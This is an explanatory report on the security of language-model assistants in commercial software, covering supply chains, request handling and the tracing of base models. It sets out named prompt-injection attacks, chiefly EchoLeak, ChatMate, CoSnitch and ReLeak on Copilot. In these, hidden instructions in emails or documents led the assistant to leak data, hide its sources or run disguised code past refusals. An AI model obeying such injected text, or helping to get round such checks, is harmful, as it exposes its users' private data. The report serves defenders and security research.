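# Security risks of language models built into commercial software

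## How a language model gets into a commercial product

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes text in reply, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Software vendors now build these models into email programs, word processors, coding tools, sales databases and support desks as built-in assistants. These assistants can read some of the customer's data and, in many products, act on it, for instance by sending a message or editing a file. The vendor has often bought the model from another company, and the customer, the organisation that pays for the product, usually cannot inspect the model or the code around it. Anyone who can steer the assistant can use whatever access it has. A flaw or outage at the model's supplier can affect every product that relies on that model.

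Estimates of how common this is depend on what the survey asks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American firms used AI in the survey period ending 3 May 2026, as did 37% of firms with 250 or more employees. The bureau had widened its question in November 2025 from AI "in producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, so older figures are not directly comparable. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used some form of AI and 18% used language models. Free tools and purchased software were the most common routes. Neither survey counts built-in assistants separately, and a firm whose office suite gained one in an update might well answer that it uses no AI.

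### From provider to customer

The process starts with a model provider, the company that trains the model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The finished weights determine how the model behaves. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

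Most commercial providers do not release their models' weights. Such models are called closed, and others can use them only through the provider or a licensed host. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model and train it further. When a developer trains an existing model further to make a new one, the existing model is called the base model.

A cloud host then runs the model on its own machines and answers requests sent over the network, though sometimes the provider does this itself. A routing service may also sit between the host and the software vendor, passing requests to any of several models. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of security flaws in the software around language models, gives the example of LiteLLM, which lets a developer call many models through one interface in one format. As a side effect, a vendor can exchange one model for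 another with little change to its own product. The vendor then builds the model into a product to sell, and the customer switches the model on or finds it already on.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook, Excel and Teams, can rely on several companies to supply and run its models. Microsoft runs some of the models on Azure, its cloud, under its own contract terms. Other models come from subprocessors, which are outside companies that handle customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms. Their models may have built-in safety measures in addition to Microsoft's. A third-party supplier can also act as an "independent processor", under its own terms and privacy commitments, but only after the customer's administrator has enabled it.

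Microsoft's named subprocessors include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Fireworks AI, which runs open models made by others. A single request can involve more than one of these models. For example, Copilot's Researcher feature can draft a report with one model and then use another to improve the draft's structure and completeness.

OpenAI's models reach Copilot by two routes. Microsoft has long run them on Azure, and in July 2026 it added versions that OpenAI operates. According to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the setting for the new route would be off at first on 9 July, then turn on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator intervened. Berry (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, explains that OpenAI's infrastructure can now handle Copilot requests that would by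 default have gone to Microsoft's. Two customers with the same product may therefore have their prompts processed on different companies' machines, depending on whether an administrator changed the setting.

Microsoft turns Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers but leaves them off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries and the United Kingdom. An administrator can reverse either default, though some features are unavailable when the models are off.

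### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee types "summarise my unread mail" into such an assistant. In Microsoft's outline of how Copilot handles a request, the user enters a prompt, the product adds relevant data, the model generates a response, and the product returns it. The outline omits the standing instructions and any filters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes the model, prompts, safety policies, retrieval components, stored memory, tools, monitoring and human operators. A fuller version of the path for a typical product is as follows.

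The employee's four words go first to a coordinating program, often called an orchestrator, which is part of the product rather than the model. The orchestrator puts a system prompt in front of them, a set of standing instructions from the vendor on matters such as the assistant's role, its tone and the subjects it should decline. Connell, a trainer who sells courses, describes Copilot's system prompt in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* as one "which you never see".

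An input filter may then check the request and can block it before it reaches the main model. The filter can be a list of rules or a second, smaller model. Filters are one kind of guardrail, which is any measure meant to keep a model from producing or doing something forbidden. Refusals that the provider has trained into the model are another kind.

The model's training data doesn't include this employee's inbox, so the product has to fetch the messages. This step, called retrieval, finds documents or messages and adds them to the text given to the model. Microsoft calls it grounding, and lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and attachments among the sources. A simple lookup is enough to find unread mail. For a vaguer request, such as "what did we agree with the Leeds office?", many products use an index that represents each passage as a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings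 have similar lists, so a search can find them without matching the exact words.

Copilot fetches only what the signed-in user already has permission to open. This limits its access, but only loosely in an organisation where staff can open far more than they need. The permission check also does not filter messages by sender, so anyone with the employee's email address can put text into the inbox, and so into the model's input. This allows prompt injection, an attack in which text supplied as data makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

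The orchestrator then calls the model by sending the system prompt, the request and the retrieved messages to the host as one long text. The model generates its reply a fragment at a time, and its weights do not change. If the assistant appears to remember an earlier conversation, this is usually because the product stored that conversation and added it to the new text.

Sometimes the model replies with a request for action instead of an answer. A tool is a function that the product allows the model to call, such as searching the mailbox, opening an attachment or creating a calendar entry. The model only writes out the function's name and the details, and ordinary software decides whether to execute the call and with whose permissions. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* describes an early form in which the product added a permitted set of Office commands to the prompt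 for the model to use in its reply. In the mail example, if one message is cut short, the model might request the rest. The product then fetches the missing text, adds it to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop can run many times before the employee sees anything.

An output filter may check the finished text for forbidden content or confidential data. The product then displays the summary and keeps a record. Copilot stores the prompt and the response in the user's chat history, which the user can review and delete. Other parties in the chain may keep their own logs, depending on their contracts.

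### Who can see and change what

No single party sees all of that path. The table shows the usual arrangement for a closed model, but contracts differ, and one company may appear in several rows.

| Party | Training data | Weights | System prompt | Filters | Logs | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Chooses it | Holds and changes them | Receives the vendor's text if it also runs the model | Trains refusals into the model; may add filters to its own service | Requests to its own service | Releases and retires versions |
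| Cloud host | No access | Holds a copy under licence | Passes through its machines | May add its own | Requests it serves | Decides which to offer |
| Routing service | No access | No access | Passes through its machines | May add its own | Requests it forwards | May choose which model answers |
| Software vendor | No access | No access | Writes and changes it | Sets its own; cannot inspect the provider's | Use of its product | Chooses the model behind the product |
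| Customer | No access | No access | Usually hidden | At most some settings | Its own users' prompts and replies | May be able to switch some suppliers on or off |

With an open-weight model, the vendor can hold the weights, test them at its own pace and keep a particular version for as long as it likes, although it still may not know what the training data contained. A customer who buys the finished product gains none of these advantages unless the vendor passes them on. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an outside user in much the same position, who can send prompts and observe outputs and may know the model's public family name, but cannot see the hidden prompts or the weights. In their account, an insider or operator may have access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions and deployment settings.

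### How this differs from other closed software

Much of this predates language models. Proprietary vendors have always kept their source code private, and customers of hosted software have long accepted updates on the vendor's schedule. Outside companies already handled business data, and Microsoft's subprocessors also include firms that supply maintenance and contract staff.

Software for building and running language models also contains ordinary programming errors. Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at an AI security laboratory of the Chinese security company 360, examined 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 such projects. The most common type of root cause, at 45.7%, was poor control of resources such as memory, files and network connections. Programmers know how to repair flaws of this kind. Fixes existed for 300 of the vulnerabilities, though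 8% of those fixes were ineffective.

Listing a product's components is harder when they include a language model. A conventional program uses libraries, pieces of code written by others, and its developers normally keep a dependency file that names each library and its version. Public databases record the known flaws in each one. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, tried to compile the same information for 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and software. They could read the libraries from the dependency files, but only 2,008 of the applications, about half, gave explicit information about the models they used, and only 308 directly mentioned their datasets. The researchers also found no standard public database of flaws in models and datasets, so they searched user discussions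 for them. The figures don't measure disclosure by commercial vendors, but they show that listing components is difficult even when researchers can read the project files.

A customer can keep a fixed version of an installed program, fingerprint it and test it before letting staff use it. Customers lost this ability years ago with hosted software, so a hosted model is no worse in this respect. But replacing a model is riskier than an ordinary update, because an ordinary update mostly affects the functions that its programmers rewrote, whereas a new model may respond differently to any input, including inputs that the vendor never thought to test.

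Most office software does the same thing each time it gets the same input and stored data, so a tester can reproduce a fault and confirm that it has been fixed. A language model, however, usually chooses each word or part of a word partly at random from likely options, so the same request can produce an acceptable answer in one run and a bad one in the next. A vendor can reduce the randomness, but a small change of wording may still alter the result. Testing therefore gives a failure rate for the inputs tried, and passing a test once is weak evidence that the model will pass it again.

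The biggest difference from conventional software is that even the model's provider, which holds the weights, cannot read them to find what caused a given action. The maker of a conventional program can, with enough patience, find the responsible lines in the source code, even when its customers cannot see inside the program.

Another break with earlier practice is that the model receives instructions and data together. A similar mixing causes the well-known problem of SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but the model in the mail example received the vendor's instructions, the employee's request and a stranger's email as a single text.

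## How outside text can take over a built-in assistant

Prompt injection works because a language model has no separate channel for commands. Vendors put markers between the parts of the text they send to the model, and providers train their models to give the vendor's instructions more weight than anything in a document. This training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a document, but nothing in the software prevents it from doing so. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces prompt injection to this design in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. He explains that by the time a model processes its tokens (words and parts of words), it cannot take into account where each one came from.

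A vendor can't solve the problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because some legitimate requests depend on those instructions. Employees ask assistants to list the tasks in a manager's email, for example, or to format a report as an attached guide requires. Whether the assistant should act on a given sentence depends on who wrote it and what the employee wanted, which may not be clear from the sentence itself.

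The attacker's text also doesn't have to be visible to a person. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026), an article for lawyers, lists white text on a white background, tiny fonts, document metadata, images and invisible characters as ways to hide it. Someone who opens the file sees an ordinary page, but the model may receive the hidden words too.

### Three conditions for data theft

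Willison argues that attackers can steal data whenever a single system can access private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The mail assistant described earlier meets the first two conditions because it reads a private inbox that any outsider can send mail to.

The third condition is easier to miss, since an assistant with no tool for sending messages may still be able to send data out. When a browser loads a picture, it sends the picture's full address to the server that hosts it, where the server's owner can record it. If the model writes a reply containing a picture whose address has a password added to the end, the browser sends the password to that server as soon as it displays the reply. A link can leak data in a similar way, but the user has to click it. Willison wrote in June 2025 that such leaks through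 links had already turned up in a dozen products.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft, but each supports something customers pay for. Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data-security company Rubrik, told reporters in Tokyo in November 2026 that the elements that make AI useful also create the risk, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. He said all three are expanding.

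### EchoLeak, from email to leak

On 11 June 2025 the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Fortune (2025) reported it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click anything. The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aim's researchers had told Microsoft about it in January.

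*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account and also promotes the guardrails that Aim sold. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, lists the same main bypasses.

The attack began with an email, which could come from any address. Only an organisation's own staff can use its Copilot, but an outsider could reach the model through the email.

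The email then had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch injected instructions before they reached the main model. The researchers worded the email as if its instructions were meant for the recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, since an injection can have almost any subject, tone or language.

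Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. A short email on one subject would match only questions close to that subject, so the researchers wrote a long one with many sections. Each section was introduced as a guide to a common office matter, such as leave or the induction of new staff, and each repeated the instructions. The researchers had considered a more refined method, but it required knowing which model Copilot used to index text, and Microsoft had not published that detail. The simpler method was enough. Retrieval failed as a boundary here because it allowed a stranger's email to be used alongside internal documents to answer a question about company policy.

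Once the email was in the model's input, the model followed the email's instructions to find the most sensitive information in that input and write it into a web address. Copilot's permission check did not prevent this, because the employee was entitled to see everything Copilot had fetched. Ravia calls this failure an "LLM scope violation": untrusted text from outside the organisation makes the model use trusted data from inside it. He argues that a precise name helps defenders build a specific remedy, as happened with one common type of memory error. Willison sees no new pattern that needs its own term. Aim had a commercial interest in the distinction, since it was offering a guardrail specifically against scope violations.

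The model's reply now contained the secret, and the attacker had to get past two more boundaries to receive it. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing them. Markdown, the simple markup Copilot uses to format replies, also allows a less common form that keeps the address apart from the link's text. The filter missed both links and pictures written in this form, and the pictures meant the attack no longer needed a click.

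The browser also enforced a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load pictures. Copilot's list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include many Microsoft services, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint function would do this only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams function needed no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

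Copilot normally cites the messages it uses to answer a question, and a citation might have alerted the employee. The email included a request that its recipient never mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

The attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat history and any files or messages that Copilot had fetched. It worked only if the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. Ravia says it worked for various topics but gives no success rate. Aim knew of no setting that administrators could have used to prevent the leak. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

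### Copilot after EchoLeak

Researchers published five more named attacks on Copilot in 2026, but not all of them concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product that works on an organisation's mail and files. Microsoft also has a separate Copilot for consumers.

| Attack and date published | Edition | What the victim had to do | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask a question that retrieved the email | By June 2025 |
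| Reprompt, January 2026 | Consumer Copilot | Click a link | By January 2026 |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Click a link | June 2026 |
| ChatMate, August 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Give Copilot a malicious document | April 2026 |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Apparently consumer Copilot | Click a link | August 2026 |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Make a request that retrieved the email | September to November 2026 |

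Researchers at Varonis, a data-security software company, developed the Reprompt attack on Copilot. The attacker's instructions were contained in a genuine Copilot link, and clicking it entered them as if the user had typed them. The Hacker News explains that Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first request, so the researchers had Copilot carry out each action twice. Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, each of which could depend on the previous answer, so examining the original link would not reveal what the attacker would ask for later. Business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not exposed.

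Five months later Varonis showed that a link could also be used to attack the business edition of Copilot. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, reports that an attacker could steal emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The attack combined prompt injection through a search link with two conventional web flaws. One was a timing fault in how the page displayed Copilot's reply, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). The link led to a Microsoft address, so filters for suspicious links might well have let it through. Varonis called the flaw critical. Microsoft rated it medium, at 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim had to click the link, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026).

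The ChatMate attack used Copilot's tool for running code. When a user asks for a chart or a calculation, Copilot may write a short program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the program's effects. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, describes how a document with hidden instructions could start this process. Copilot's safety checks refused code that inspected its surroundings, so Lahav's team disguised such code as a harmless performance test. The disguise usually worked, though in rare cases Copilot unpacked the code without running it and then declined to continue.

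A conventional flaw in Azure's software for isolating programs then let the code escape the sandbox to the machine underneath, which, unlike the sandbox, had an internet connection. The attacker could now type requests to the victim's Copilot, read the complete answers and decide what to ask next, while the victim saw only a harmless reply about the document. According to Head Topics, Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 reward. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8.

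Varonis found CoSnitch, a set of flaws in Microsoft Copilot, by asking Copilot why it had refused earlier requests. The explanations revealed enough about the safeguards for the researchers to work around them, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. If a user then clicked a prepared link, Copilot could send out data from the conversation, or from Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar if the user had connected them. A malicious web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's stored memory when the user asked for a summary, and these would remain even if the user changed their password. TechRadar does not say which edition of Copilot was affected, but the link used the same web address as Reprompt's, which suggests the consumer edition. Microsoft learned of the flaws in December 2025 and fixed them in mid-August 2026. They share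 the identifier CVE-2026-24301 and a severity score of 8.8.

The team that discovered EchoLeak now works for Cato Networks, which sells security products for AI. In December 2026 it returned with three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as successors to the first. As with EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email and waited for Copilot to retrieve it. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report, describes the three ways out:

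- The reply contained a picture that the browser loaded automatically, and Microsoft's Bing servers passed the data on to the attacker (CVE-2026-124115).
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, and Microsoft's servers leaked data while processing it in the background. This happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file (CVE-2026-124132).
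- Code running in Copilot's sandbox sent data straight out, although Microsoft's documentation promises that such sandboxes allow no network traffic in either direction (CVE-2026-78501, severity 8.6).

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft issued fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Customers can use the same code tool in assistants they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those assistants.

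### Closing one route at a time

Microsoft fixed all of these flaws, usually without customers having to do anything. But several of the attacks rely on similar weaknesses. EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft service that would contact an outside address on request. Antipov reports that SearchLeak used Bing for this, and that the first ReLeak path used a similar Bing channel without needing a click. Cato was reporting ReLeak to Microsoft within about ten weeks of the SearchLeak fix.

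Bing was already on the list of permitted picture sources that Ravia printed in 2025. If Microsoft had checked after EchoLeak whether each site on that list could forward a request, it might have found the Bing route a year before Varonis did. Similarly, Microsoft fixed the ChatMate sandbox escape in April 2026, but by August Cato had found another way to get data out of the code tool.

New functions give an assistant more ways to send data out, which makes earlier security reviews incomplete. EchoLeak sent data out through the links and pictures in a chat reply, and two of the ReLeak paths depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. PC Perspective's *Leveraging Copilot In Excel To Steal Data Without Any User Interaction* (March 2026) described a conventional web flaw in Excel that could make Copilot's Agent mode send out the contents of open workbooks.

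Blocking the ways data can leave a product is the more promising repair because a vendor can at least try to list them all, whereas no one can list every way to word an instruction. But it doesn't fix the underlying fault. Antipov notes that Copilot could still treat text from an untrusted source as part of its task, despite Microsoft's changes since EchoLeak. McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, had raised the same concern about the SearchLeak patch.

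This series of patches suggests that customers should expect more such flaws, but it is poor evidence that Copilot is less safe than its competitors. Widely used software always accumulates patches, and browsers have had far more. The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking, and Copilot is an attractive target for researchers, whom Microsoft pays for their findings. Finding flaws may also be getting easier. Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

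### Other vendors and other kinds of harm

The Hacker News's report on Reprompt listed similar findings about other companies' products. Four of these findings show how much the attacker's starting point can vary.

| Product and name of the attack | What the attacker controlled | What the assistant could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini Enterprise (GeminiJack) | A shared document, calendar invitation or email | Sensitive company data |
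| OpenAI's ChatGPT with connected apps (ZombieAgent) | Text that reached ChatGPT through a connected app | The user's data and ChatGPT's stored memory |
| Anthropic's Claude for Excel (CellShock) | A data source used in the spreadsheet | The contents of the user's file |
| Cursor, a coding tool, with Amazon Bedrock | A malicious link that opened Cursor | Spending limits and access keys |

The Hacker News reports no fix for any of the four. It also names Slack AI, Notion AI and IBM Bob among the products in which hidden instructions could lead to data theft, but gives no details.

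Two of the attacks in the table show how hard it is to block every way of leaking data. CellShock made Claude write a spreadsheet formula that sent data out, so the leak didn't need a link or picture in a chat reply. ZombieAgent gave ChatGPT a list of web addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could then leak a secret one character at a time by opening the addresses in the right order. Forbidding an assistant to compose new addresses would not stop this, because the assistant only chooses among addresses it was given.

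Willison's three conditions concern data theft, but an assistant that can act may do damage without sending any data out. Zero Day Initiative's *The December 2025 Security Update Review* (2025) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, for the JetBrains programming tools. A programmer can allow the assistant to run certain commands without asking each time. Malicious text in an untrusted file could attach further commands to the permitted ones, and these would also run without confirmation. Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2025-64671, in December 2025.

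Asking the user to approve every action is a weaker protection than it appears, because an attacker can falsify the contents of the approval request. In an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, which affected Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat in a code editor, the programmer approved a different action from the one described on the screen.

### What security advisories record

Named attacks attract publicity, and companies with something to sell reported nearly all of those above. Five university researchers took a broader sample in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026). They searched the advisories (public notices of flaws in particular software packages) on GitHub, a site where developers share code, for terms connected with language models. They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, covering 133 packages.

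Some packages had little to do with language models, so the researchers sorted the packages by hand. That left 260 advisories for packages that certainly or possibly belonged to language-model systems. Two researchers independently assigned a random sample of 100 of these advisories to the risk categories published by OWASP, a security organisation. An advisory could fall into more than one category. Their agreement was well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, and they settled the remaining differences by discussion.

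| Risk category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain: compromised models, data, tools or other components | 44 |
| Excessive agency: too much autonomy or too many permissions for the model | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |

More than a third of the sample, 37 advisories, fell into several categories, often because injected text reached a program that would execute whatever the model wrote. Among all 295 advisories, the most common programming error was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. The researchers found no new type of programming error specific to language models.

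GitHub labels security advisories by the type of programming error and has no field to record that a model was involved. For example, the label for a flaw in the spacy-llm package correctly identifies code injection but doesn't show that an attacker could reach the flaw through the text of a prompt. Anyone who counts only the labels will therefore underestimate how often models are involved.

These figures cover reported flaws in open-source packages. They do not measure how often attackers exploit those flaws, and they would not normally include a flaw in a hosted product such as Copilot. The 18% figure is still a useful check on the impression the named attacks give, because most reported flaws in this software fell outside the prompt-injection category. Even when an attack begins with injection, the damage often depends on an ordinary programming error that a vendor knows how to fix.

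### Demonstrations and real attempts

Researchers carried out all six Copilot attacks as demonstrations. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no ReLeak victims when it published. The companies behind the demonstrations sell protection against such attacks, and they choose which products to test and which results to announce. But the flaws were real, and Microsoft assigned severity scores, changed its systems and, for ChatMate, paid for the report.

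The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because these attacks leave customers little evidence to find. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser contacted Teams, which looks like normal office traffic, and the request to the attacker's server came from Microsoft's side. In the second ReLeak path, the data left after the conversation was over. Microsoft is better able than its customers to search for past abuse, and its own statement is the main evidence that EchoLeak was never exploited. Criminals may also have had little reason to use these attacks, since stolen passwords and ordinary phishing already get them into many mailboxes.

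People outside security research have begun to try cruder forms of prompt injection. Smith describes a Brazilian court petition in which lawyers had hidden an instruction for the court's AI system to contest the petition only superficially. The system flagged and blocked the instruction. In Connecticut, a man representing himself in *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group* hid instructions in white text in his filings for any AI reviewer to agree with him and treat an earlier ruling as a mistake. He lost his electronic filing privileges when the text was discovered. The court said that it did not use AI to review filings, but his opponent's lawyers might have put them through an AI assistant. Neither attempt involved stolen data. Both were discovered, but a hidden instruction that succeeded would give its victim much less reason to look for it.

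## Tracing which model a product was built on

When researchers find a weakness in a language model, customers need to know which of the products they use contain that model. A product's name may not tell them, because a vendor can take another company's model, train it further and sell the result under its own brand. After a seven-month investigation of Chinese models with the House select committee on China, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use these models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees compare the models with Chinese telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. Models are harder to trace than installed equipment, because anyone can copy an open-weight model, rename it and build it into other products. The committees want to restrict Chinese models, but the same difficulty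 applies to open-weight models from any country.

### How one model descends from another

The most direct way to build a new model from an existing one is to train the existing one further. A developer starts with the base model's weights and adjusts them, often in two stages. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict more text of a chosen kind, such as computer code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training program changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

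Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging their weights, so the result has several parent models. In distillation, they train a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

Two models are more loosely connected when one generates training examples for the other or grades its answers. Training text generated by a model is called synthetic data. A developer might start with one company's weights, generate examples with a second company's model and grade the answers with a third's.

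The House committees report that federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If so, an American product built on a Chinese base model may have some abilities copied from another American company's closed model.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, launched its own-brand model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post gave prices and test scores and called the model "frontier-level", but did not mention that another company had made its base model.

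Within hours, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer called Fynn found the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in data that Cursor's servers returned. The first part matches Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in January, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

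Cursor soon confirmed it. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, a narrower claim than Robinson's.

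The share of computing power measures how much work Cursor did, but not how much of Kimi's behaviour remains. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, was built on the same version of Kimi K2.5, and this time Cursor named the base. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor put its own share of the computing at 85%. The base model's share therefore fell from about 25% to 15%, although both products started from identical weights.

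Cursor had permission to use Kimi. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". But many developers complained that Cursor had presented Composer 2 as more independent than it was, and having permission does not resolve that complaint.

Cursor later described the model's origin in detail. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all from Chinese developers, among the candidate base models. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 partly on the basis of three evaluations, which measured what a model knew about coding, whether it could keep track of many edits to a file, and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. None of them tested security. Cursor then continued Kimi's pretraining on a mixture of mostly code and trained it further with reinforcement learning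 in simulated Cursor sessions. Rush also names Kimi K2.5 and thanks its team in Cursor's post about the report, *A technical report on Composer 2*.

The base model may soon change again. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". The committees have also recommended banning Chinese-developed models from work under federal contracts. If such a ban had been in force in March, a contractor could not have known from Composer 2's launch post that the ban applied to the product.

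### Cognition's SWE-1.5

Cognition, another San Francisco company that sells coding tools, disclosed less about its model SWE-1.5. According to Maruccia in *US "vibe coding" startups soar in value*, it said only that it had used "a leading base model" with an open-source licence. When users asked SWE-1.5 what it was built on, its answers appeared to refer to GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu AI. Zhipu then suggested the base might be GLM 4.6. Cognition did not comment.

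This evidence is weaker than the evidence about Composer 2. A model's answer about its own identity is unreliable, because its training text may contain other models' descriptions of themselves. Zhipu knows its own models well, but it said only "may be", and it benefits from being associated with a successful American product. GLM 4.6 is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed base for SWE-1.5. The base of the first Composer model is also uncertain. Maruccia reports that users noticed it sometimes writing in Chinese, but a model from any country could do that if it was trained on enough Chinese text.

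Cognition has since become more open. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) names Kimi K2.7 as that model's base, and *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) names Kimi K3 as the base of SWE-2. Both posts also give test scores for the base. On Cognition's own coding benchmark, SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Kimi K3 44.2%. Once a vendor names the base, customers can look up what others have found about it, including its weaknesses, which they could not do with any confidence for SWE-1.5.

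### Six kinds of information about origin

A customer may need to know more than the name of the base model. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) distinguish six kinds of information about a model's supply chain. They work for Cisco, which makes networking and security products, and VAIL, which develops a way of comparing models. The table applies their list to Composer 2 and Composer 2.5.

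| Kind of information | What it covers | What is public about Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model | Moonshot made the base; Cursor trained it further and sells the result |
| Model-weight provenance | Which earlier weights it came from, and through what changes | Kimi K2.5, then continued pretraining and reinforcement learning |
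| Data provenance | Where the training and test data came from | The added pretraining data was mostly code |
| Model-mediated training influence | Which other models wrote examples, gave feedback or graded answers | Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 |
| Operational control | Who hosts the model, updates it or keeps technical authority over it | Fireworks AI hosted Kimi K2.5 for Cursor |
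| Behavioural characteristics | How closely its behaviour resembles that of other models | Cursor says Composer 2's test scores differ from Kimi's |

What a customer needs to know about a product's model depends on the customer's concern. A company that fears its source code might reach China needs to know who hosts the model and keeps the logs. Knowing that Moonshot trained the base model is not enough to establish this, because another company can run an open-weight model without giving its developer any access. Chang and colleagues therefore argue that the publisher's home country is a poor guide to technical risk, although it can matter directly under sanctions or procurement rules.

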